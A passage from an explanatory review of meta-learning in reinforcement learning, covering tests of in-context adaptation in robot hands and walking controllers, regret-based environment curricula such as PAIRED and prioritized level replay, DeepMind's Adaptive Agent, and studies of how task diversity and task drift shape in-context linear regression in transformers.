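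Those scores measure how well training carried over to the real hand, and a robust fixed policy could also have achieved them. Akkaya and colleagues therefore ran further tests to see whether the network was learning as it handled the cube. They defined meta-learning narrowly, as learning about the physics of the current environment within a single task, which engineers call online system identification. A positive result would therefore not mean that the hand could learn a new task without further training.

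The tests of behaviour all took place in simulation. In each of 10,000 trials, the hand tried to flip the cube onto a new face 50 times, and the researchers timed each flip. The first flip was the slowest, and times then fell by about 1.6 seconds, to around 4 seconds per flip.

The average time per flip can fall even if the hand isn't learning, because the hand may drop the most difficult cubes early and leave only the easier ones. Akkaya and colleagues prevented this by timing only the trials that reached all 50 flips. But every trial began with the cube in a random position, so the hand might have become faster simply by getting a better grip.

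To check this, they wiped the network's memory in the middle of a trial without changing the cube, the hand or the physics. The next flip took longer, and the times then fell again. A policy that made no use of its history would have been unaffected. But the delay was much smaller than the one at the start of the trial, so a better grip probably accounts for a good part of the original 1.6 seconds. The test also doesn't show what the memory contained. Because the network's sensor readings are noisy, a memory that only tracked the cube's motion would also need a moment to recover.

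Next, Akkaya and colleagues resampled the physical parameters but kept the network's memory. Flips slowed and then sped up again, and the hand was more likely to drop the cube than after a memory wipe. They suggest that the network was still making movements suited to the old physics. If so, its memory contained some information about the environment. But the experiment doesn't separate the effects of unfamiliar physics from those of an out-of-date memory. A further run could test this by changing the physics and wiping the memory at the same moment, and if the hand dropped the cube less often than when the memory was kept, the old memory was doing harm.

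Breaking a random joint tests adaptation to a change in the hand itself. Failures jumped when the joint stopped moving, then gradually became rarer. This decline is hard to interpret because trials with the worst breakages tend to end first, leaving the milder ones. Flip times are better evidence, and they kept improving over all 50 flips when the joint was broken from the start. A hand whose joint broke midway never quite caught up with one damaged from the start, perhaps because its memory had settled on the undamaged state or because it had less time to adjust. Neither performed as well as an intact hand.

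In the last test, Akkaya and colleagues trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from the policy's memory whether a physical parameter was above or below its average. At the start of an episode, the probe did no better than guessing, which would be right 50 per cent of the time. Within a few seconds it was right more than 80 per cent of the time about the cube's size, but only 50 to 60 per cent of the time about its mass. The policy had not been explicitly trained to store either quantity. Mass was easier to predict from the memory of the policy for the block task, possibly because that policy tossed the block and so depended more on its weight. That would fit the general rule that training favours learning about a quantity only where it affects the score.

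A successful probe shows that the information is in the memory, but not that the policy uses it. For instance, a cube's size affects where the fingers rest, so a probe could recover size from a memory that tracked finger positions, even if the policy did not use size to choose actions. A more direct test would replace the memory formed while handling a large cube with one formed while handling a small cube and check whether the grip changed to match.

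Probes of four policies for the block task also offer some evidence about disruption itself. As the randomisation ranges widened, the probes' accuracy for size rose from 68 per cent to 75, 79 and 83. This is what we would expect if more varied training encourages more learning about the environment. But the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from variety.

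### Controls for old evidence

An agent that uses its history can also be misled by it. When a robot steps from ice onto gravel, for example, what it remembers about walking on ice can lead it to move the wrong way. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey agents that adapt through their context while their weights stay fixed, and argue that average reward is a poor measure of this ability. Two agents can have the same average even if one recovers immediately after each change and the other does badly after each change but makes up for it in between.

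They propose testing a frozen policy in the same situation with at least four different histories:

- no history;
- evidence from the current conditions;
- the same current evidence plus evidence from before the change;
- the full history, cut off exactly where the conditions changed.

The run with no history shows how well a fixed way of acting could do. Comparing the two middle runs shows how much old evidence lowers the score. Suppose a robot on gravel scores 40 with no history, 80 with recent experience of gravel, and 60 when its memory also contains a long walk on ice. Experience of gravel raises its score by 40 points, and the old memories lower it by 20. For a fair comparison, the histories should match in length and format, with neutral filler where the old evidence would go. The old evidence should also have been useful when the agent gathered it, because an agent can easily ignore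 a poor example.

Run and Ding also recommend bringing the original conditions back. An agent that discards its whole history at every change will recover quickly on gravel but will have to learn about ice again. Another control is to test on environments from a held-out generator, a program that was not used to produce the training environments. New environments from the training generator share its assumptions, so using a different one makes it harder for a policy to succeed by recognising familiar templates.

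These recommendations apply to training as well as testing. Duan and colleagues' method clears the network's memory whenever the task changes, so nothing the network remembers becomes false. Training therefore doesn't reward learning when to disregard old evidence. It would if the conditions changed while the network still remembered the old ones. For this reason, Run and Ding advise checking whether the training data contain cases in which useful evidence stops being valid.

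They leave robotics outside their main scope and have not tested the controls they propose. But the controls require only a frozen policy and a memory that the experimenter can edit, and the robot hand had both. Wiping the hand's memory is much like the run with no history. Redrawing the physics is like the run with old evidence, but it lacks a matched comparison.

### Unfamiliar bodies and damaged legs

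Liu and colleagues also tested their recent walking controller, which trained on random bodies and kept its memory through falls, on simulated versions of ten existing robots that were not in its training set. They scored each run from 0 to 1 by how far the robot got towards a random goal. The controller averaged 0.96 with no earlier experience of the body and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Controllers trained specifically for each robot averaged 0.99.

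The robots reached most of that performance almost at once, so it is hard to tell whether they learned quickly or were already robust. TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, showed the clearest gain, with its score rising from 0.87 to 0.96 with practice. In a harder test, Liu and colleagues doubled the training ranges and measured how long randomly generated robots stayed up during a six-second attempt. Robots of all four body types lasted longer when they had more time to practise. Because they practised before the scored attempt, the test comes close to comparing a filled memory with an empty one.

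Testing on the ten robots also comes close to testing on a held-out generator, because some had features that the program for random bodies could not produce, such as unusual hip angles or offset joints. In another demonstration, the researchers locked the wheels of a wheeled robot while it was rolling. It began to walk, and when they unlocked the wheels it went back to rolling. This resembles the test in which old conditions return, although it was a demonstration rather than a series of counted trials.

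Disruption and memory were not enough to produce these results. A different recurrent network with the same training averaged only 0.37. Another controller, which received a description of each body but could remember only 64 time steps (a little over a second), averaged 0.78. Its lower score suggests that a long memory helps, but the two controllers also received different inputs, which may explain some or all of the gap.

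Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, studied a single four-legged robot whose body could change. They designed the adaptation mechanism themselves, as Kumar and colleagues did. One network learned to walk with the robot's true joint limits and weight as inputs, and a separate network learned from labelled examples to estimate those quantities from the last 0.4 seconds of movement. On the real robot, they compared this system with the same walking policy given a fixed description of a normal, unloaded robot, running ten trials per condition.

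| Change to the robot | Success with estimates | Success with fixed description |
|---|---|---|
| Front-right leg limited to 30% of its range | 80% | 20% |
| Front-right leg limited to 10% of its range | 30% | 0% |
| Extra load of 2.5 kg | 70% | 30% |
| Extra load of 5 kg | 50% | 0% |

The table shows that this policy depends on up-to-date information about the body, but not that a learner beats the best fixed policy, because the policy in the right-hand column had learned to rely on a body description and was then given a false one. A fairer comparison would be with a policy trained on the same range of bodies without a description, since that training would push it towards a gait that suits many of them. The tests also changed only properties that had varied in training, and a 5 kg load was well within the training range of up to 7 kg.

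Li and colleagues also changed the robot while it walked, by restricting the leg or adding the 5 kg load. The estimates settled on the new values within about 0.4 seconds, and the gait changed to match. They describe representative trials of these changes but give no success rates. The three systems compare with the controls as follows.

| Test | Robot hand | Walker trained on random bodies | Quadruped that estimates its body |
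|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy without useful history | Slower after a memory wipe | Falls sooner without practice | Fails more often with a fixed description |
| Change while old evidence is in memory | Slows, then recovers | Recovers in demonstrations | Recovers in representative trials |
| Matched runs with and without old evidence | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Conditions from outside the training generator | Real hand | Ten unseen robots, cut legs | Real robot, but familiar kinds of change |
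| Return of the original conditions | Not reported | One demonstration with wheels | Not reported |

The quadruped's history window holds only 20 time steps, so old evidence drops out within half a second and can do little lasting harm. The walker trained on random bodies can use up to about 18 seconds of history. This helps it learn from its falls, but a misleading memory could also affect it for much longer, which makes the missing comparison more important.

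In simulation, Li and colleagues also trained a policy that went directly from recent history to action, with no labelled estimates of the body. This policy could learn to adapt only through randomization, and it generally did worse than the versions with a trained estimator. When engineers can name the quantities that will change, training a network to estimate them may therefore work better than relying on randomization alone. Liu and colleagues' approach has the advantage when nobody can list the changes beforehand, as when a robot loses its lower legs.

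## Choosing tasks at the edge of what the agent can do

Random disruption can waste much of an agent's training. A robot that already walks well learns little from another flat floor or from a slope so steep that it always falls. In both cases its attempts all score about the same, so the outer loop has no better behaviour to reinforce. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) makes the same point about choosing levels uniformly at random, where a level is one generated version of an environment, such as a maze with a particular layout. An automatic curriculum instead tracks the agent's performance and picks tasks near the limit of its ability. Automatic domain randomization is a simple example, because it widens the range of a randomized setting only when the policy performs well at the edge of that range.

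Randomly generated levels also seldom have structure. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained agents to find a goal in small gridworlds. When they placed blocks at random, the blocks rarely lined up into walls, so the agents got almost no practice with mazes. One alternative is minimax training, in which an adversary builds whatever level gives the agent the lowest score. But the adversary can do this by sealing off the goal, so that nothing the agent does can change its score.

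### Ranking levels by regret

Dennis and colleagues proposed choosing levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score:

regret = U(π*) − U(π),

where U is the total reward on the level, π is the agent's policy and π* is the best policy for that level. Suppose an agent has three levels to train on.

| Level | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
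|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Maze with a way through | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Maze with the goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Uniform sampling gives each level a third of the training, and a minimax adversary picks the sealed maze. Regret is highest for the maze the agent could solve but usually doesn't. Once the agent scores 0.88 on that maze, regret there falls to 0.02, and a harder maze can replace it.

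The difficulty is that nobody knows π* in advance. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that practical methods therefore have to use substitutes for regret. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, uses a second agent. It trains three networks together: a protagonist, which is the agent they want to improve; an antagonist, which plays the same levels; and an adversary that builds the levels. Each round has four steps:

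1. The adversary places the agent, the goal and then the obstacles, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the adversary and the antagonist to increase this number, and the protagonist to reduce it.

If the antagonist's best run in the solvable maze scores 0.9 and the protagonist averages 0.3, the adversary's reward is the difference, 0.6. It gets no reward for a sealed maze because both agents fail. Quick solutions score higher, so the adversary does best with the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. The levels therefore get harder in small steps. However, the estimate can't distinguish a solvable level that neither agent has solved yet from an impossible one.

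Dennis and colleagues proved that if all three networks reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly play their best response, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Training may not reach such an equilibrium. They tested the protagonist on mazes designed by people, with five training runs and ten attempts per run. It solved one maze in 40 per cent of attempts and another in 18 per cent. Agents from minimax training solved the first in 10 per cent of attempts and never solved the second, and agents trained on random levels solved neither.

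These scores measure how well an agent does on a maze it has never seen, but not whether it improves there. In a second experiment, which used a simulated hopping robot, the policies had no memory, yet PAIRED still made them more robust to changes in mass and friction than minimax training did. A regret-based curriculum can therefore produce a better fixed policy as well as a better learner.

### Replaying the levels that still surprise the agent

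Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, left out the adversary. Their method needs only a simulator that can recreate a level from its identifying number, and it works as follows:

1. Before each episode, the algorithm decides at random whether to play a new level or replay an old one.
2. After the episode, it scores the level by the average size of the value function's errors, that is, how far the predicted reward was from the reward the agent obtained.
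3. It ranks the levels by score and gives the level ranked k a weight of (1/k)^(1/β). A small β concentrates training on the top few.
4. It mixes the resulting probabilities with a second set, proportional to the number of episodes since each level was last played. The second set has weight ρ and ensures that no score gets too far out of date.

Suppose the three levels rank in the same order by value error as by regret. With β and ρ both at 0.1, as in Jiang and colleagues' main experiments, the replay probabilities are as follows.

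| Level | Rank | Probability from rank alone | Episodes since last played | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with a way through | 1 | 99.9% | 1 | 90.9% |
| Open room | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 3.1% |
| Maze with the goal sealed off | 3 | 0.002% | 6 | 6.0% |

Value errors can stand in for regret because the agent's results are erratic on levels at the limit of its ability, so the value function keeps mispredicting them. On an impossible level, the value function soon learns to predict failure, and its errors shrink. The substitute is imperfect because a level whose outcome depends on luck also produces lasting errors. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, a problem that matters more as environments grow, and proposed a better estimate.

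In 16 video games with 200 training levels each, replay raised the average score on unseen levels by 28 per cent compared with uniform sampling, and the gains were statistically significant in ten games. In a maze environment, an agent trained with replay on 6,000 levels outscored one that sampled uniformly from about 4 billion, so the choice of levels can matter more than their number. As with PAIRED, these results measure performance on new levels, not learning within them.

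An adaptive curriculum also adds its own disruption. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the agent's behaviour determines which levels come next, and those levels change its behaviour. The task distribution therefore keeps shifting as long as the agent improves.

### The Adaptive Agent

The strongest early evidence that such a curriculum can produce a general learner comes from DeepMind. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained their Adaptive Agent in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that the agent sees through a first-person camera. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) had introduced a task space that combined games, worlds and other players. XLand 2.0 builds on it by adding rules that change what objects do, which might, for example, turn a yellow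 sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come close together. The rules, objects and goals allow more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the largest training pool held 25 billion.

Many tasks hide some or all of their rules. In one, the agent has to hold a black cube, but no black cube exists at the start. One hidden rule creates it from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects that the agent needs. The agent cannot know these rules on its first attempt, so it has to experiment and remember the results.

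During training, the agent made one to six attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. As in Duan and colleagues' method, the agent kept its memory across all attempts at a task, while the world reset after each one. The memory was a Transformer, a network that can look back directly at earlier moments, and it covered about 1,800 time steps, or at least six attempts. Bauer and colleagues adapted level replay by scoring each task on the last attempt only. Early errors may just reflect useful exploration, but errors on the last attempt suggest that the agent still can't do the task after a chance to learn it. The curriculum therefore favoured tasks at the limit of what the agent could learn in a few attempts.

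After training, the researchers froze the agent's weights and tested it on 1,000 held-out tasks. On more than 80 per cent of these tasks, its final score rose with the number of attempts. The world reset each time, so the gain had to come from memory, whereas a better grip or position could explain part of the robot hand's improvement. A comparison agent trained only on single attempts did no better on the first attempt, so the ability to adapt had not reduced the agent's initial skill.

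Bauer and colleagues also compared the agent with 100 human players on 30 hand-designed tasks. The players first practised on 23 other tasks. Because people remember earlier tests, each player was given each task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight attempts. The median scores of both the agent and the players rose with more attempts, and on most tasks the agent improved at least as steeply. These results compare how fast they adapted after very different amounts of preparation, since the agent had trained for 100 billion steps. Absolute scores are less comparable, partly because players reported lag.

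The agent did not explore more when it had more attempts. Its first-attempt score was the same whether it had one attempt or eight, although it could see how many remained. This may have been the best strategy for these tasks. Or training may have discouraged the agent from giving up early reward to gain information, because reward counted on every attempt and later reward counted for less.

### How new the held-out tasks were

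The 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks. Bauer and colleagues used new world layouts and excluded every test game (the combination of goal and rules) from training. But the test tasks used the same four shapes, three colours and handful of relations, such as "near" and "touching", so high scores show generalization to new combinations of familiar parts.

The 30 hand-designed tasks go further, because people chose them to require different kinds of behaviour. In one, hidden rules destroy any object the agent lifts, so it has to push things with its body. Most training tasks required lifting. The hand-designed tasks still used XLand's objects and physics, and they were not fully held out, because Bauer and colleagues used scores on them to select the settings for training their best agent.

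A task called Spacer Tool was beyond the agent's ability, though people could do it. The player has to use one object to push two others together, because touching either of those two directly destroys it. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, and even watching a person succeed on the first attempt did not help the agent.

Demonstrations did help in other tasks, although the agent had never trained with them. When another player controlled its body for the first attempt, the agent often did better afterwards, mainly on short navigation tasks and tasks with one or two rules. Its inner loop could therefore use a kind of evidence that was absent from training, which is a modest sign that it generalizes beyond the training distribution.

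### What the agent's adaptation depended on

Bauer and colleagues varied the main ingredients separately. Network sizes in the table count only the parameters of the Transformer.

| Ingredient | Comparison | Result on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | Uniform sampling, a filter for suitable tasks, or replay | Filter and replay far ahead of uniform; replay best, especially with many attempts |
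| Task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | Larger pool better, with a bigger gain for the larger network |
| World layouts | One empty room or 4,000 layouts | In the empty room, scores fell above 42 million parameters; with many layouts they rose to at least 75 million |
| Network size | 6 to 265 million parameters | Larger better, especially with more attempts |
| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 time steps | Longer better, especially with more attempts |
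| Memory type | Recurrent, recurrent with attention, or Transformer | Transformer best; plain recurrent network failed to adapt |
| Attempts in training | Up to 6 or up to 24 | Gains stopped after 13 attempts with the former; with the latter and longer memory, they continued for over 30 minutes |

The filter compared ten attempts by the agent with ten by a policy that did nothing. It rejected a task if doing nothing scored well, if the agent already succeeded too often, or if the agent's scores hardly varied. Even this crude check worked much better than sampling tasks uniformly. But both curricula raised first-attempt scores as well as later ones, so only part of their benefit was faster learning.

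More memory helped the agent only if the extra memory was useful during training. In the 24-attempt experiment, lengthening the memory without adding attempts did not improve performance.

These comparisons used one training run per setting. Across five repeated runs of one version, the median score had a standard deviation of at most 0.04, so chance probably doesn't explain the large differences. The comparison of world layouts is weaker, because the two sets of agents also learned from different teachers, which are already trained agents whose actions the new ones imitate at first. Without a teacher, the 265-million-parameter network did worse than a network less than a tenth of its size. Bigger networks also take more computation to run, and at equal total computation the best size was about 57 million parameters.

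### Worlds made by other models

More recent projects generate worlds automatically. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses a foundation model to write levels as code, then favours levels that the agent solves only some of the time. *SIMA 2* (2025) placed an agent inside Genie 3, a neural network that generates a world and simulates the effect of each action. The agent trained in urban worlds and was tested in held-out natural ones. But it improved by training further on its own experience, which is outer-loop learning, so the result is little evidence of what a frozen agent can learn.

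*Vintix II* (2026) studies learning with frozen weights. It trained a Transformer on recorded behaviour from 209 tasks in ten domains, held out 46 more, and reported that the model adapted to unseen tasks much better than earlier models of its kind. An earlier system had adapted well to its training tasks but poorly to new ones.

### Training environments for language-model agents

Developers now generate environments for language models on a large scale. *EnvSched* (2026) lists suites of 85, 191 and 1,000 environments in which agents use software tools. *RLVE* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 400 environments whose difficulty adjusted to the model's ability. The model's average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 percentage points, compared with 0.49 points when it continued its original training with more than three times the computing power.

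Curricula for language models often use the same idea as regret. If a model solves a problem with probability p, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). The variance is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) describes a method that estimates p for each problem and picks the problems where p is closest to one half. *SPADE* (2026) is closer to PAIRED because it trains an environment designer alongside the agent and rewards the designer using an estimate of regret based on hints.

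The main results in much of this work are higher scores. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, trained 849 models to predict how the mix of environments affects performance on other tasks. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents in fictional worlds built entirely by rules, and the agents then did better at real searches. Facts about a fictional world are useless outside it, so the agents must have learned general search skills, though a fixed policy could have the same skills.

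*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) comes closer to testing adaptation. It gave agents pairs of command-line tasks, one ordinary and one with the environment altered so that the usual approach might not work. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised scores on both but left a significant gap between them. Adding altered environments to training improved performance on held-out alterations. Telling the agents what had changed closed much of the gap, so part of their difficulty was probably discovering the change. Still, a small gap would not be conclusive evidence of adaptation, because a robust fixed policy could also produce one.

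*Meta-TTL* (2026) measures improvement over several episodes of the same task, resetting the environment each time and weighting later scores more heavily. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 average 0.6, while the same scores in reverse average 0.4. An agent that scored 0.6 every time would also average 0.6, so the individual scores are still needed to show whether an agent improved. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* compared a language model that kept its experience in context with the same model starting afresh on each task. Over 109 tasks, the best way of keeping experience raised mean success from 28.8 to 49.4 per cent. This comparison measures inner-loop learning directly, but it doesn't identify which part of the model's earlier training produced the ability.

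*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) tests the effect of training more directly by comparing two agents trained with equal compute, one on single episodes and the other on series of episodes in which early discoveries could help later. The second agent's chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts rose more with extra attempts. More varied guessing can also raise that chance, so a stricter test would clear the context between attempts and measure how much of the advantage remained. *MAGE* (2026) extends this kind of training to games against varied opponents, where the agent has to work out how to exploit each one.

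Hoppmann and Scholz warn that, without precise measures, it is hard to tell whether large models' abilities amount to genuine meta-learning. For environment curricula, the most informative experiment would be to train two copies of a model on the same pool of environments, one with an adaptive curriculum and one with uniform sampling. Researchers would then freeze both copies and compare how much they improve over repeated attempts in environments from a different generator, with and without their earlier experience in context.

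## Setting how many tasks there are and how fast they change

An adaptive curriculum changes the tasks and also picks better ones, so it is hard to tell how much of its benefit comes from change. Small synthetic problems allow a cleaner test because experimenters can fix the difficulty and vary only the number of tasks and how fast they change. Linear regression is especially useful because the best possible learner has a known formula.

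### Two ways to learn a line from examples

In in-context linear regression, each task is a hidden list of D numbers, w. The experimenter draws a random input x, also D numbers long, and computes

y = w·x + ε,

where w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ε is random noise with variance σ². A transformer receives a sequence of such pairs, all made with the same w, and predicts each y from its x and the pairs before it. It never receives w. For the walking robot, w would be the condition of the ground and the pairs would be its recent steps.

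In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew M tasks from a normal distribution before training and used only those. Each training sequence used one of the M tasks, chosen at random, with new inputs and new noise. A network trained this way can estimate w in two different ways.

The memorising predictor compares the examples with every training task wᵢ and averages the tasks, giving more weight to those that fit better:

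ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

Ridge regression ignores the training tasks and fits the examples directly:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists their outputs and I is the identity matrix. The σ²I term pulls the estimate towards zero while examples are few.

Suppose D is 1, so each task is the slope of a line, and the only training tasks are slopes of 1 and −1. The noise variance is 0.25. At test time the true slope is 0.5, and each example happens to be x = 1, y = 0.5.

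| Examples so far | Memorising estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

On an unfamiliar task, more examples make the memorising predictor assign more probability to the wrong slope. But on a familiar task, it does better than ridge. If the true slope is 1 and the first example is x = 1, y = 1, it estimates a slope above 0.99, while ridge estimates 0.8.

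Both predictors learn in the inner loop, but the memorising predictor learns only which familiar task it is facing, much as Kumar and colleagues' robot identified its conditions. A network can therefore adapt when tested on its training tasks and still fail on any other task.

The Bayesian argument of Ortega and colleagues predicts that the network will memorise here. When training contains only M tasks, the memorising predictor is the Bayesian forecast and has the lowest possible training loss, so a network that uses ridge regression instead has not minimised its loss.

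### The task-diversity threshold

With enough training tasks, transformers stop behaving like the memorising predictor and do well on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer on tasks with D = 8 and up to 16 examples per sequence. With up to about 64 training tasks, it matched the memorising predictor and did poorly on new tasks. As M rose further, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and at 32,768 tasks it matched ridge even on tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. The memorising predictor, given the same 32,768 tasks, still did much worse on new ones.

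Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by increasing the number of training sequences per task at each value of M. It lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, the extra data made the network more like the memorising predictor, while above it the extra data made the network more like ridge. More training on the same tasks can therefore help or harm performance on new ones, depending on how many tasks there are.

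The threshold roughly doubled each time D doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, which is slow compared with the growth in the space of possible tasks. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that network deeper or wider raised it. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. Engineers therefore cannot use 16,384 as a target for robot floors or software environments, where it is also unclear how to count distinct tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* reports a similar switch from a specialised to a general solution, using a measure of diversity other than the number of tasks.

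### Changing the task set during training

Raventós and colleagues fixed their set of tasks before training began. In *Temporal Task Diversity*, Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues (2026) let the set change during training, which makes theirs the most direct experiment on repeated change. They trained 8-layer transformers on eight-dimensional tasks for 524,000 steps. The set contained M tasks at any moment, where M was a power of two from 2 to 4,096. For each setting, they trained seven networks from different random starts.

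In one version of the experiment, every task drifted a little at each training step. The proposed new value of a task t was

(1 − γ/2)t + √γ ξ,

where ξ is fresh random noise and γ sets the speed. A further rule occasionally rejected a proposal, so that each task always remained a typical draw from the same normal distribution. Raising γ therefore made the tasks change faster without making them harder or more extreme. The first term shrinks the old value by a factor of 1 − γ/2 per step, so a task loses most of its resemblance to its former self in about 2/γ steps. That is 200,000 steps at the slowest speed, γ = 10⁻⁵, and 200 at γ = 10⁻².

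In the other version, each task kept the same value for a while and then jumped to another at a random moment. Each task took R different values over the run, with R set to 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. At R = 100, a value lasted about 5,240 steps on average.

Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues then measured how far each trained network's predictions were from those of the two formulas, both on the tasks current at the end of training and on new ones. When the tasks did not change, networks moved from memorising to ridge as M rose, as in the earlier work. When the tasks drifted or jumped, networks switched to ridge at lower values of M, and faster change lowered the switching point further. The researchers did not repeat the whole sweep with different amounts of data, so their threshold is the point where networks switch after one particular length of training, a looser measure than that of Raventós and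 colleagues.

They also followed networks through training with M = 32, which is well within the range where networks memorise if tasks stay fixed. These networks output a probability distribution over y, so they can generate their own data. The researchers had a network generate a sequence from an empty context, fitted a line to it, and repeated this 5,000 times. This showed how much probability the network gave to different tasks before it received any data.

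| Speed γ | Steps for a task to change substantially (2/γ) | Predictions | Tasks the network expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Memorising | The 32 tasks |
| 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | Memorising the current set | Close to the current 32 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,000 | Shifting towards ridge | Between the current 32 and the full range |
| 10⁻² | 200 | Shifting further towards ridge | Between the current 32 and the full range |
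| 10⁻¹ | 20 | Close to ridge | The full range |

These results come from one training run per speed, but the jumping tasks gave the same pattern.

Under slow change, then, networks kept memorising the current tasks as those tasks changed over hundreds of thousands of steps. The outer loop did the adapting, although the training loss alone would have made the networks themselves look adaptive. With its weights frozen, such a network would be a specialist in the 32 tasks current when training ended. The example of the robot on two floors led us to expect this when conditions change very slowly. Testing a network with frozen weights on new tasks, or on tasks from early in the run, would show whether it is a specialist or a general learner.

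Near the switch, a network may alternate between the two. In a one-dimensional version with a single drifting task, the network's expectations sometimes followed the task and sometimes stayed centred on zero while the task moved away, so a single checkpoint from such a run could show either behaviour.

When very few tasks changed very fast, the networks learned neither method. With two tasks drifting at γ = 10⁻², none of the networks settled, and their errors swung widely. Their loss was close to that of ridge regression but their predictions were not, so an engineer who checked only the loss might have mistaken a broken run for a general learner. A few other runs also diverged, and Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues replaced seven of them in their main results. One of the seven had no drift, so drift was not the only cause of instability.

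The successful networks were tested on new tasks from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, and ridge regression is the best method for all of them. The experiment shows that changing the tasks during training can shift a network from memorising a set of tasks to learning any task in that family. It does not test whether the network could learn a curve instead of a line.

### Is it just the number of tasks?

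Changing the set also increases the number of tasks over the whole run. With M = 32 and R = 100, a network trains on 3,200 different tasks, so it may behave just like one trained on a fixed set of 3,200. If so, changing the set would only be an indirect way of adding variety.

Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues reject this explanation. If only the total M × R mattered, raising R from 1 to 1,000 would cut the M needed for ridge by a factor of 1,000, but the actual reduction was much smaller. Many networks were trained on more tasks in total than the fixed-set threshold and still memorised the current set.

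The results also rule out the idea that training works like Bayesian inference over all the network's training data. Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever order the data arrive in. Over a long run, both kinds of change cover the full normal distribution, so a Bayesian learner should end up with ridge regression in both cases, but the slow-change networks did not.

Two explanations remain. One is that networks forget early tasks, so training would depend on how many different tasks they see within some window of recent steps, and faster change fits more tasks into that window. The other is that training favours stable solutions. A network that memorises has to relearn its answers whenever the tasks change, whereas ridge regression stays correct, so each update can reinforce the same structure.

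The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because faster change both increased recent variety and made memorising less stable. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues suggest cycling through a fixed pool of tasks. Memorising the current set would still be unstable, but variety could not exceed the size of the pool. If faster cycling still favoured ridge once the memory window covered the whole pool, stability would be the better explanation. One could also estimate the length of the memory window at one speed of change and check whether it predicts the results at another.

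The answer would affect how engineers schedule training. If only recent variety matters, an engineer could get the same benefit by mixing more tasks into each batch without changing the set of tasks. If stability also matters, changing the tasks has a separate benefit, and rotating through a modest number of environments might be enough.

### When diversity stops an agent from improving

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It introduces a gridworld called Banyan, in which a reinforcement-learning agent carries, transforms and combines objects to make a goal object. Each task has a layout (the walls and the objects' starting positions), a topology (which steps of the recipe depend on which) and an assignment of particular objects to the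 recipe. The agent can see the whole grid and a description of the goal, but not the recipe. It earns 1 point for making the goal object and loses 1 for a combination that uses up something it needs.

The agent trained on one set of tasks and then moved to another, with its weights updating throughout. Seth and colleagues measured the change in success at the boundary:

Δ = success at the start of the new set − success at the end of the old one.

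If the first set contained few tasks, success fell sharply when the agent moved to the second. With more layouts, object assignments or topologies, Δ rose towards zero, so the agent began the second set about as well as it had finished the first. More topologies also raised its score on the first set after it had trained on the second, but more layouts or object assignments made no visible difference. This is probably because the same order of steps works across layouts, while each new topology requires a different order.

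The problem appeared over a longer sequence, when Seth and colleagues trained agents on ten sets in a row, each made from n layouts and n topologies. With n = 16, success at the end of each set rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With n = 256, it reached 0.79 on the third set and only 0.81 on the tenth. Final success fell steadily as n grew beyond 16.

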